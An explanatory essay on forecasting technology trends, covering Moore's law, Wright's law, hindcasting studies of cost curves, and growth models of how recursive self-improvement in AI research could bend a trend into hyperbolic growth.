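# Forecasting from past trends when a technology speeds up its own progress

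## The question and its background

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by extending the curve that fits its past values. People use it for populations, prices and, very often, technologies. The best-known technological case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The law held for decades, during which human engineers designed the chips with growing help from software.

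That last fact complicates forecasting, because if chips, or programs running on them, come to do most of the designing, the progress that the curve measures will have helped to change the process behind it. A forecaster can still extend the past trend, but that trend reflects what human engineers achieved at human speed, and it is not obvious what it implies about other kinds of designers. The same difficulty arises with AI systems that do AI research. Writers on the subject use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which a system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements.

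### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore made his first forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), when he ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. He based it on the cost per component. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the piece over more of them, so each gets cheaper. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so beyond some size the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason to expect the rate to change much for at least ten more years, which gave a forecast of 65,000 components by 1975.

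Gordon Moore had little evidence for his 1965 forecast. The Computer History Museum's *1965* timeline entry describes a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. Ethan Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, adds that the last point came from a product Fairchild had not yet released.

What made the line straight was the scale of the graph. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is exactly as tall as the step from 1 to 2. If a quantity N starts at N₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years

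N = N₀ × 2^(t/d), and so log₂ N = log₂ N₀ + t/d.

The second formula describes a straight line that rises one step with each doubling. Moore's line was at about six steps in 1965, which is 2⁶, or 64 components. At one step a year, it would reach 16 steps by 1975, which is 2¹⁶, or 65,536 components.

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and his forecast had turned out well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated the past growth into its causes rather than simply extending the trend. The number of components per chip had doubled annually since 1959, growing about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which let manufacturers pack more into the same area, for about 32. Together these make 640, which left a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore attributed it to circuit and device cleverness, as engineers had learned to waste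 less of the surface on isolation and wiring.

On a logarithmic scale, such factors add instead of multiplying. Chip area contributed about 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6, for a total of about 16 doublings in 16 years. Moore expected area and line width to keep improving at the same rate. But he thought cleverness could yield perhaps one more factor of four, because the newest memory chips were already close to the maximum practical density. Area and line width alone give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore himself estimated a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

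Starting from 65,000 components, ten more years of annual doubling lead to about 67 million, while doubling every two years leads to about 2 million. Moore forecast "several million". Mollick reports that the doubling time did settle at around two years by the late 1970s, but the memory chips Moore had in mind, called charge-coupled devices, failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once instead of over the five years he expected. Moore's model of the causes contained a mistake, but he predicted the new rate correctly, and his forecast was much more accurate than extending the earlier trend would have been.

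### What an extended line takes for granted

Anyone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that its slope will stay the same. The slope is the sum of contributions from several causes, so it will stay the same only if each cause keeps contributing as much as before, or if increases in some contributions exactly offset declines in others.

A curve's trend-generating process is the combination of people, tools, money and physical facts that produces it. For example, a child's height may rise by six centimetres a year for several years because of food, sleep, hormones and bones that can still lengthen. Nobody extends that trend to the age of thirty, because everybody knows that the process stops. Forecasters of technology rarely know as much about the processes behind the trends they study.

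The process behind Moore's law included engineers, their software, the machines that etch circuits onto silicon, funding, and belief in the law itself. Mollick writes that chip makers came to build their production schedules around the expected doubling, which made the law partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The record was also not quite as regular as its reputation. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only chips near the limit of what manufacturers could make, and chips from those years would have fallen below the line. The measure also changed, from the number of components per chip at the lowest cost per component, which Moore used at first, to the density of memory chips or the speed of processors, which later writers used. Mollick found that density doubled about every 26 months across 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, when business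 writers were quoting 18 months. He concludes that "Moore's law" names several laws that replaced one another. Forecasters who rely on it should know that it held for decades only in a loose sense.

Design software contributed to progress in computing from early on. In 1965 Moore hoped that "newly devised design automation procedures" might turn a logic diagram into a working circuit without special engineering. Mollick counts computer-aided design among the causes of growing density. Computers were therefore helping to design computers during the years the curve covers, and part of the later dispute depends on this.

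### The outside view and the inside view

When forecasters suspect that simply extending a past trend will mislead them, they can take an outside view, which means forecasting from the results of similar past cases without modelling the details of the present one. The alternative is an inside view, which means forecasting from a model of the causes at work in the present case.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates both with an episode from the 1970s. He had assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40 percent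 had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book.

Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that if the forecaster chooses the comparison cases well, their results show roughly where the answer lies. He says the team's own estimate went wrong because its members extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were easier than the rest, and did so when they were most committed to the project.

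So in Kahneman's example, extending a trend is the inside view. Elsewhere, people call trend extrapolation an outside view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed the methods that people in his circle called by each name, and extrapolation is on both lists. It counts as an inside view when it comes with an argument for extending that particular trend rather than another. Kokotajlo would drop both terms and have people name the method they are using.

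The terms "inside view" and "outside view" remain useful if one keeps to their narrow definitions. A forecaster takes an outside view by looking up how often technology trends have continued and applying that frequency to chips. Moore took an inside view in 1975 when he divided his curve into area, line width and cleverness. Simply extending one curve is neither, and a forecaster who relies on it needs support from one of the two views.

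### Feedback and three kinds of growth

Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects the process itself. With savings, for example, the bank pays interest on the balance and adds that interest to the account, so the next year it pays interest on a larger sum.

How fast such a balance grows depends on the form of the feedback. Suppose a saver starts with 100 and earns 10 in the first year. If she puts the interest in a drawer every year, there is no feedback, and her total wealth grows by 10 each year. This is linear growth. If she leaves the interest in the account at a fixed 10 percent, her wealth grows by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If she leaves it in and the bank raises the interest rate in proportion to the balance, the growth rate itself rises as the balance grows, which is hyperbolic growth.

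| Year | Linear: 100 + 10t | Exponential: 100 × 1.1^t | Hyperbolic: 1,100 / (11 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 183 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 367 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 1,100 |
| 11 | 210 | 285 | no finite value |

In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes 5.5 years, the second 2.75 and the third less than 1.4. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the formula goes to infinity at a finite date, here year 11. A real bank balance cannot become infinite, so the formula must stop describing it by that date. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential column forms a straight line, the linear column bends downward and the hyperbolic column bends upward.

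After two years, the three balances in the table are 120, 121 and 122. With a little noise in the data, nobody could tell which kind of growth was under way, even though the forecasts for year 10 differ by a factor of more than five.

Feedback can also be too weak to keep growth going. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron could split atoms and so release more neutrons. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod step by step, which raised k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. At each step the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. A forecaster who had only the record of the counts would have expected the same at the next step. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve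 inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

Fermi could predict the break because he understood what neutrons do in uranium. Yudkowsky says that he does not mean Fermi's pile as an analogy for AI, and that nobody understands the difficulty of improving an AI system nearly as well.

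### Good's argument and the 2008 debate

In 1965, the same year Moore's law was published, the statistician I. J. Good published the idea that machine intelligence might feed back on itself. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, considered a machine that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

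Good's argument leaves out quantities. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements might shrink from one generation to the next, or each might take longer to find than the last. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes by analogy with Fermi's k. If the returns on each round of improvement are too small, the process fizzles out. If they are just large enough to sustain it, growth speeds up gradually along with the rest of the economy. If they are much larger and come quickly, the explosion follows. Good gave no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the others. In a sentence reproduced by the quotation library organism.earth, he did say that people would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. They did not, which counts against his timing but hardly affects his argument, since that concerns what happens once the machine exists.

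The longest early dispute over the argument was mainly between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) Hanson opened on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools using those same tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

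By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. Their estimates reflected different methods. Hanson relied mostly on what economists had learned from past growth, while Yudkowsky distrusted extending any trend past a change in its causes.

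That difference raises two questions. The first is whether a forecaster can extend a trend through a change that the trend itself helps to cause. Moore faced an easier version in 1975, when a known cause was running out and he could estimate how much it had contributed to the trend. No such estimate is possible for a new cause that grows with the technology, because it has made no past contribution. The second question is whether past data can test an idea about something that has not happened before. At an early meeting, Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether his theory's predictions fitted previously observed growth curves. Yudkowsky later wrote that the question had surprised him because he had "never thought of that at all".

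## When extending a technology trend works

A forecaster who extends a curve needs some reason to think that similar curves continue. One way to test this is to collect the cost histories of many technologies, extend each curve using only data from before a chosen year, and compare the forecasts with what happened next. Researchers call this hindcasting, and it is an outside view in the strict sense. Extrapolation did well in several large tests run by J. Doyne Farmer, now at Oxford, and his co-authors.

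### Six formulas and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas for how costs fall, using yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar power, aluminium and beer. The data for each technology cover 10 to 39 years.

One formula was Moore's law, which this literature uses more broadly than the original to mean that the cost of any given technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Goddard's formula instead ties cost to the current year's production, on the theory that large factories are cheaper per unit. The other three were a combination of Moore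 and Wright, a combination of Wright and Goddard, and Wright's law with a one-year delay.

For each technology and each possible starting year, the team fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast the later years. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because adding adjustable parts to a formula never worsens its fit to the past. The combination of Moore and Wright fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it from the comparison.

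The other five did about equally well. The team took the square root of each forecast's logarithmic error, which started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast. A typical forecast missed by about 10 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of nearly 3 after twenty. Even the twenty-year forecast is informative, because a cost that falls 10 percent a year falls about eightfold in that time.

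Of the formulas tested, Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

### The random walk with drift

An average error over 62 technologies does not tell a forecaster how much to trust one particular forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out an error band for single technologies. They started by changing the model. The usual method is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which treats any departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond assumed that departures last. In their model, called a random walk with drift, the cost each year starts from wherever it stood the year before:

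y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster adds h × μ to the latest value of y.

Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and since they are independent their variances add up, to K²h after h years. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited record. With m yearly changes to average, the estimate has a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after h years it has grown h times and its variance h² times. Together:

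variance of the forecast error = K² × (h + h²/m)

A longer record reduces only the second term. The table applies the formula with K = 0.15, the value for solar modules, and gives the factor by which a forecast is off when the error is one standard deviation.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes on record | 33 yearly changes | Unlimited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
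| 10 | 2.27 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 2.34 | 1.96 |

The length of the record hardly matters for forecasting next year's cost, but it matters a great deal for forecasting cost twenty years out. Even a long record can't remove the error caused by future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of data and looking up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. This is probably because shocks are correlated over time, so a year of unusually slow progress tends to follow another. When they added this correlation to the model, with the same strength for every technology, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon.

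They had chosen the strength of the correlation, 0.63, to produce that match, so the overall size of the errors is not independent confirmation. Averaging the technologies' own estimates gave only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the data. It is more impressive that a single number worked across twenty horizons, and that errors shrank as the records got longer, by about as much as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. If drifts changed a lot over time, old data would be misleading and longer records would help less.

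Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The simple formula gives a variance of 0.0225 × (17 + 8.8) = 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76, or a factor of 2.1. Allowing for runs of shocks raises the factor to 2.8. The 95 percent band is then about 2 cents to $1.18, and Farmer and Lafond estimate about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

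Part of that period has now passed. The same calculation gives $0.30 for 2023, and Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical module cost in that year at $0.26 per watt. (The first figure is in 2013 dollars and the second in 2020 dollars, which matters little next to a band this wide.)

The method is most informative for technologies that improve fast. Their costs also fluctuate more, but not enough to cancel the advantage. Transistor costs in the data had a drift of −0.50, which reduces the cost by a factor of about 150 in ten years, while the error at one standard deviation is a factor of about 3. For solar modules, the cost falls by a factor of 2.7 in ten years, and the error is a factor of 2.1.

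### How the alternatives have done

Extrapolation also has to be compared with its usual alternatives, expert judgment and detailed models. Farmer and Lafond cite nuclear power in the United States, where forecasts underestimated costs by roughly a factor of three for several decades. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, large models of the economy and climate substantially overestimated the future costs of renewable energy in the past, while forecasts from time series did quite well.

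*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a more recent comparison by Meng and colleagues (2021), who also found that projections from Wright's law were more accurate than expert estimates of energy costs. The paper also describes a way to use experts when a technology has no long record. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies of that type. For wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The experts helped choose the comparison class, much as Seymour Fox did for Kahneman's textbook.

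### Wright's law and the loop inside the trend

Wright's law and Moore's law seem to disagree about why costs fall. Under Moore's law progress comes with time, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law it comes with production, and the usual explanation is learning by doing: the more units people make, the better they get at making them. As a formula, with x for cumulative production,

cost = B × x^(−w)

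so that each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate w at 0.38. Each doubling therefore multiplies the cost by 0.77, a fall of 23 percent.

Now suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

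cost = B × A^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law, with cost falling at the rate w × g. For solar modules g was 0.318, which means a doubling about every 2.2 years, and w × g comes to 0.121. The rate that Lafond and colleagues measured directly from costs and dates was also 0.121. For transistors the two figures are 0.494 and 0.498. Sahal had pointed out the equivalence in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that it held across their database, because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

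This makes it very hard to tell the two laws apart. Lafond and colleagues compared them on 51 technologies, and Wright's law did only slightly better even though it was given the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Cumulative production is a running total, so booms and slumps in yearly output barely disturb it, and it tracks time closely. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially to separate the laws.

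Moore's law and Wright's law fit the past equally well, but their forecasts diverge once production growth changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then. Solar electricity in 2050 would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth, a small difference compared with the error band.

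Lafond and colleagues leave out the further complication that causation also runs from cost to production. Lower prices increase sales, and the resulting growth in production lowers costs further. This feedback loop can operate for decades without changing the shape of the curve.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that w = 0.38, that sales would grow 10 percent a year at a constant price, and that each 1 percent fall in price adds 1.5 percent to sales. The initial growth lowers cost by 3.8 percent a year. The lower cost adds 5.7 percentage points to sales growth, which lowers cost by a further 2.2 percent. Each round is 0.38 × 1.5 = 0.57 times as large as the one before, so their total is finite. Sales grow about 23 percent a year and cost falls about 8.8 percent a year. The loop has more than doubled the slope of the trend, but because both rates are constant, the trend is still a straight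 line on a logarithmic scale.

Extending this line gives a correct forecast as long as the loop keeps its strength. The forecaster doesn't need to know that the loop exists, because its effect is already in the data. If buyers lost interest in further price cuts, the line would flatten. If the multiplier rose from 0.57 to 1 or more, the rounds would no longer shrink and there would be no steady rate to extend.

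### When the forecast becomes a plan

Mollick notes that chip makers built their production schedules around Moore's law. A new generation of chips requires new machines, chemicals and design software from many different companies at about the same time. A supplier has no one to sell to if it is ready two years early, and it loses customers if it is two years late. The companies therefore benefit from a common timetable, and from the 1990s they set one out in joint roadmaps, which listed the features chips would need in each coming year and the technical problems the industry would have to solve first.

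A roadmap makes the trend more likely to continue in the near term because it pulls progress towards the planned rate. Companies that fall behind have a strong reason to spend more and catch up, while those ahead have less reason to hurry because the rest of the supply chain is not ready for them.

The same effects reduce what a forecaster can learn from a smooth curve about anything else. If companies were aiming at the schedule, ten doublings on time are better evidence that the industry could meet it ten times, perhaps with a growing research effort each time, than that chips naturally improve at this speed. The doublings do not show how fast progress would have been without the plan, and they are a poor guide to the speed of designers who do not depend on the same timetable.

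But roadmaps cannot fully explain steady progress. The costs of polystyrene and Japanese beer also fell roughly exponentially, and their makers are unlikely to have coordinated on a published rate. *The real cost of sequencing*, a review mainly about DNA sequencing, offers a more general explanation. Each innovation starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and a long exponential trend appears when new innovations keep taking over from old ones. On this account, the trend lasts as long as people keep finding new innovations.

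### What the sample contains

Even a well-tested trend can hide a change that is already under way. Baumgärtner and Farmer found this when they split wind and solar costs into parts, using data from 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind. For solar, the cost of the modules and the cost of everything else in an installation both fell by about 12 percent a year. For wind, turbines got about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other costs did not fall over almost three decades, possibly because bigger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up a growing share of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off at about $35, which a forecaster would miss by extending only the trend in total cost.

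Moore used this method in 1975, and it combines trend extrapolation with an inside view. Baumgärtner and Farmer checked the result for wind by leaving out the latest years and forecasting them. They say that two global cost series are too short to test the global models meaningfully, so they rely on the earlier studies of many technologies for those models.

Those earlier studies have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear decline, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. They judged this on the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably have failed the test, and its bad forecasts would have been left out of the results. The results held up when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random,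 but that check cannot detect a bias that all of the remaining technologies share.

Nagy and colleagues kept some of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond later dropped, such as refined cane sugar, so this selection bias affects their results less. But they too used whatever data they could find, and people mostly compile long cost records for products that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues say that their own sample, which overlaps heavily with the other two samples, probably has a strong bias.

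The sample is also narrow. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are computer hardware or electronic components. Many series have just 15 or 20 yearly values. There is some sign that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few technologies have records long enough to test this. Computers may instead improve faster than the trend. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which would make Moore's law an approximation that holds for only a few decades at a time.

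Very young technologies have hardly any trend to extend, so forecasts depend mostly on the forecaster's assumptions. *The structure of technological learning* examines devices that split water to make hydrogen. Even with the same assumed learning rate, its projections differ materially depending on whether experience in one region or with one design lowers costs for the others.

The tests do cover some structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in the process behind a series. Farmer and Lafond saw several in their data and left them in, so the error band allows for breaks of the size and frequency that these industries experienced. But in all 53 cases, people in companies made the improvements throughout, and no series includes a period in which the product replaced them. Computer hardware comes closest, because software gradually took over parts of the design work. For a technology that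 does replace the people improving it, a forecaster can still put past drift and noise into the formula, as some do with trends in AI capability, and get an error band. But the hindcasts can't be used to estimate how often the outcome would fall inside that band.

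## Weak and strong feedback

The loop between solar module prices and sales can make a trend steeper without bending it. Other loops bend the trend upward, and some have almost no effect. Yudkowsky tried to distinguish these cases in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson. His example is a friend who needs compound interest explained to him.

### Bonds and compilers

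The friend earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. On Yudkowsky's advice he buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays him $500 a year, and he spends that too. He correctly points out that he has used past earnings to raise his future earnings. But his total earnings after t years have gone from 100,000 × t to 100,500 × t, so they still grow in a straight line.

The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. Yudkowsky tests this plan by imagining that the friend receives an unexpected $10,000. If he invests $100 a year regardless, he will spend the windfall and earn no more than he would have without it. If he invests half of any money he finds, at 5 percent interest he will earn an extra $250 every year, and he can invest part of that too. The test shows whether the amount he has accumulated affects how fast he earns more.

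A loop that passes the test can still be very weak. If the friend invests 0.1 percent of everything he earns at a 5 percent return, his income grows exponentially but takes nearly 14,000 years to double. If he invests half, it doubles about every 28 years.

Yudkowsky's example of a one-off gain from software is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. An optimizing compiler is designed to make those instructions run fast. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler. But the new compiler uses the same methods as the old one, so compiling the code again produces the same instructions, only sooner. Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond.

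The windfall test is a thought experiment in which a technology's developers get a much better version of it in a sealed box, so they can use it but can't learn how it works. If they would then improve the technology much faster, the feedback is strong. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's engineers would hardly speed up with computers from ten years in the future, though a former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments.

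### The growth law

Economists have a formula that makes this test quantitative. It comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be the level of the technology and R the research effort, meaning the quantity of research work adjusted for quality. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

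where c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent β measures diminishing returns. At constant effort, the growth rate falls by β percent when the technology improves by 1 percent. If β is 0, progress never gets harder, and if β is 1, the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles.

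The shape of the curve depends on how the growth rate itself changes. Write g for the growth rate of A and r for the growth rate of R. Taking logarithms of the formula and following them over time gives

growth rate of g = λr − βg

More effort pushes g up, while the technology's own progress pushes it down.

Suppose first that effort is constant, so r is 0. Then g falls if β is positive, and after t years it is g₀ / (1 + βg₀t), where g₀ is its starting value. For example, a technology that starts out doubling every two years has a g₀ of about 0.35. If β is 1, g falls to 0.08 within ten years. The technology improves 4.5-fold in that time, whereas extending the initial trend would have predicted 32-fold.

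If effort instead grows exponentially at a rate n, then g settles at λn/β, where the two terms cancel. When g is above that value, difficulty increases faster than effort and progress slows, and the reverse happens when g is below it. With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and effort growing 10 percent a year, the technology improves 20 percent a year. This is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it lasts only as long as effort keeps growing, which depends on continuing to hire researchers.

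Feedback enters when effort depends on the technology. Suppose R rises as A^κ, where κ is the feedback strength, the percentage by which effective research effort rises when the technology improves by 1 percent. Then r = κg, and

growth rate of g = (λκ − β) × g

If λκ is below β, each improvement adds less to research than to the difficulty, and growth fades. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λκ is above β, growth is hyperbolic.

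By the same calculation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λκ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 24 months.

| κ | 2nd doubling (months) | 5th doubling (months) | 9th doubling (months) | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 96 | 384 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 29 | 48 | 96 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 24 | 24 | 24 | no limit |
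| 0.55 | 23 | 21 | 18 | 59 years |
| 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 12.6 years |

With κ at 0.55, growth is already hyperbolic, but after more than seven years the doubling time has fallen only from 24 months to 21. Few forecasters would notice that change in noisy data.

In practice, people often keep adding researchers while the technology also helps them. Then r = n + κg, and if λκ is below β, growth settles at λn / (β − λκ). With κ at 0.25 and effort otherwise growing 10 percent a year, the feedback doubles the technology's annual improvement from 20 to 40 percent, much as in the solar example.

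*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies the same law to the case in which AI does all the research and effective research labour is proportional to the quality of the software. That makes κ equal to 1, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, but full automation alone doesn't guarantee acceleration.

When feedback passes through several steps, κ is the product of their strengths, so a single weak step weakens the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. If a 1 percent gain in algorithms adds 0.5 percent to capability, and a 1 percent gain in capability adds 0.8 percent to research effort, then κ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

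The parameters can also change as the technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. Suppose each initially uses 50 units of compute. Making one of them ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 to 55, but a second tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5. Progress may accelerate for a while, but it stalls unless AI starts to improve the other algorithm too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

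Feedback can also strengthen over time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. It argues that AI may be different because the systems could take over a growing share of the research tasks, so that each advance speeds up more of the work. In the growth law, κ would then rise over time, and a value estimated while people do most of the work could later be too low.

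### Researchers who run on their own chips

To illustrate strong feedback, Yudkowsky imagined chip researchers who are themselves software, in the form of simulated human brains. He took Moore's law to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months, which differs from the usual two years for transistor counts. After the first doubling, the simulated researchers think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work takes only 9 months by the calendar. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and so on:

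18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

The sum assumes that the researchers move to faster chips only once each doubling is complete. If they upgrade continuously, and y is the number of months of work they have experienced, then

dy/dt = 2^(y/18)

because their speed at any moment is that of the chips they have designed so far. The solution goes to infinity after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. The first doubling now takes 13 months and the second 6.5.

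This example sets λ and κ to 1 in the growth law, since chips that are 1 percent faster yield 1 percent more research per calendar month. It also sets β to 0, because the same researchers keep doubling chip speed every 18 months of their own time without any more help. Real chip makers did get more help, and estimates of β for semiconductors are well above 0.

Yudkowsky avoids this by making a much larger assumption, that the whole economy runs on the chips, including the customers and investors, and that robots keep pace with them. Hiring and investment then speed up along with the research, so whatever combination of cleverness and growing budgets produced the past curve would produce it again, but faster. If only the engineers sped up, while budgets and factories kept to a human pace, growth would be hyperbolic only if β were below λ.

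The simulated researchers pass the windfall test easily. Given chips from six doublings ahead, they think and make progress 64 times as fast in calendar time. The only change they notice might be that the planets seem to move more slowly. By contrast, Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years ahead might let Intel's human engineers double chip speed in 17 months instead of 18. If λ is 1, that implies a κ of only about 0.01.

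The scenario also shows that strong feedback shortens a plateau in progress only by as much as earlier progress has sped up the researchers. Suppose that human engineers would make no progress between 2020 and 2030, and then have a breakthrough. The simulated researchers would need ten years of their own time to get through the same problem. If they started at human speed in 2008, they would have completed eight doublings by their own year 2020 and would be running 256 times faster, so the plateau would last about two weeks by the calendar. If they had hit it at the very start, before any speed-up, it would have taken the full ten years.

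Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and did not expect any real machine to do infinite computation in finite time. His point was that a feedback loop can look harmless in historical data. As long as researchers think at a constant speed, past data fit the hypothesis that chips double every 18 calendar months just as well as the hypothesis that they double with every 18 months of researchers' thinking. The two hypotheses give different forecasts only if researchers speed up, and choosing between them requires knowledge of how chips are made.

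By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would be more likely to improve its own algorithms or spread to existing computers than to wait for a new generation of chip factories.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how such growth might end. At first the growth rate climbs, because automation shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a fast exponential, and finally the technology approaches an absolute limit. If this is right, a hyperbola would fit only part of the first phase, so the date when its formula goes to infinity would be of little use as a forecast.

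### How a smooth curve can hide a threshold

Fermi's reactor in Chicago passed from weak to strong feedback without any warning in the shape of the earlier curves. Each neutron led on average to k new ones, those led to k² more, and so on. When k is below 1, this chain adds up to a finite total:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

One stray neutron therefore produces a total of 10 neutrons if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. This is why the count levelled off at each rod setting until k reached 1, where the sum has no limit.

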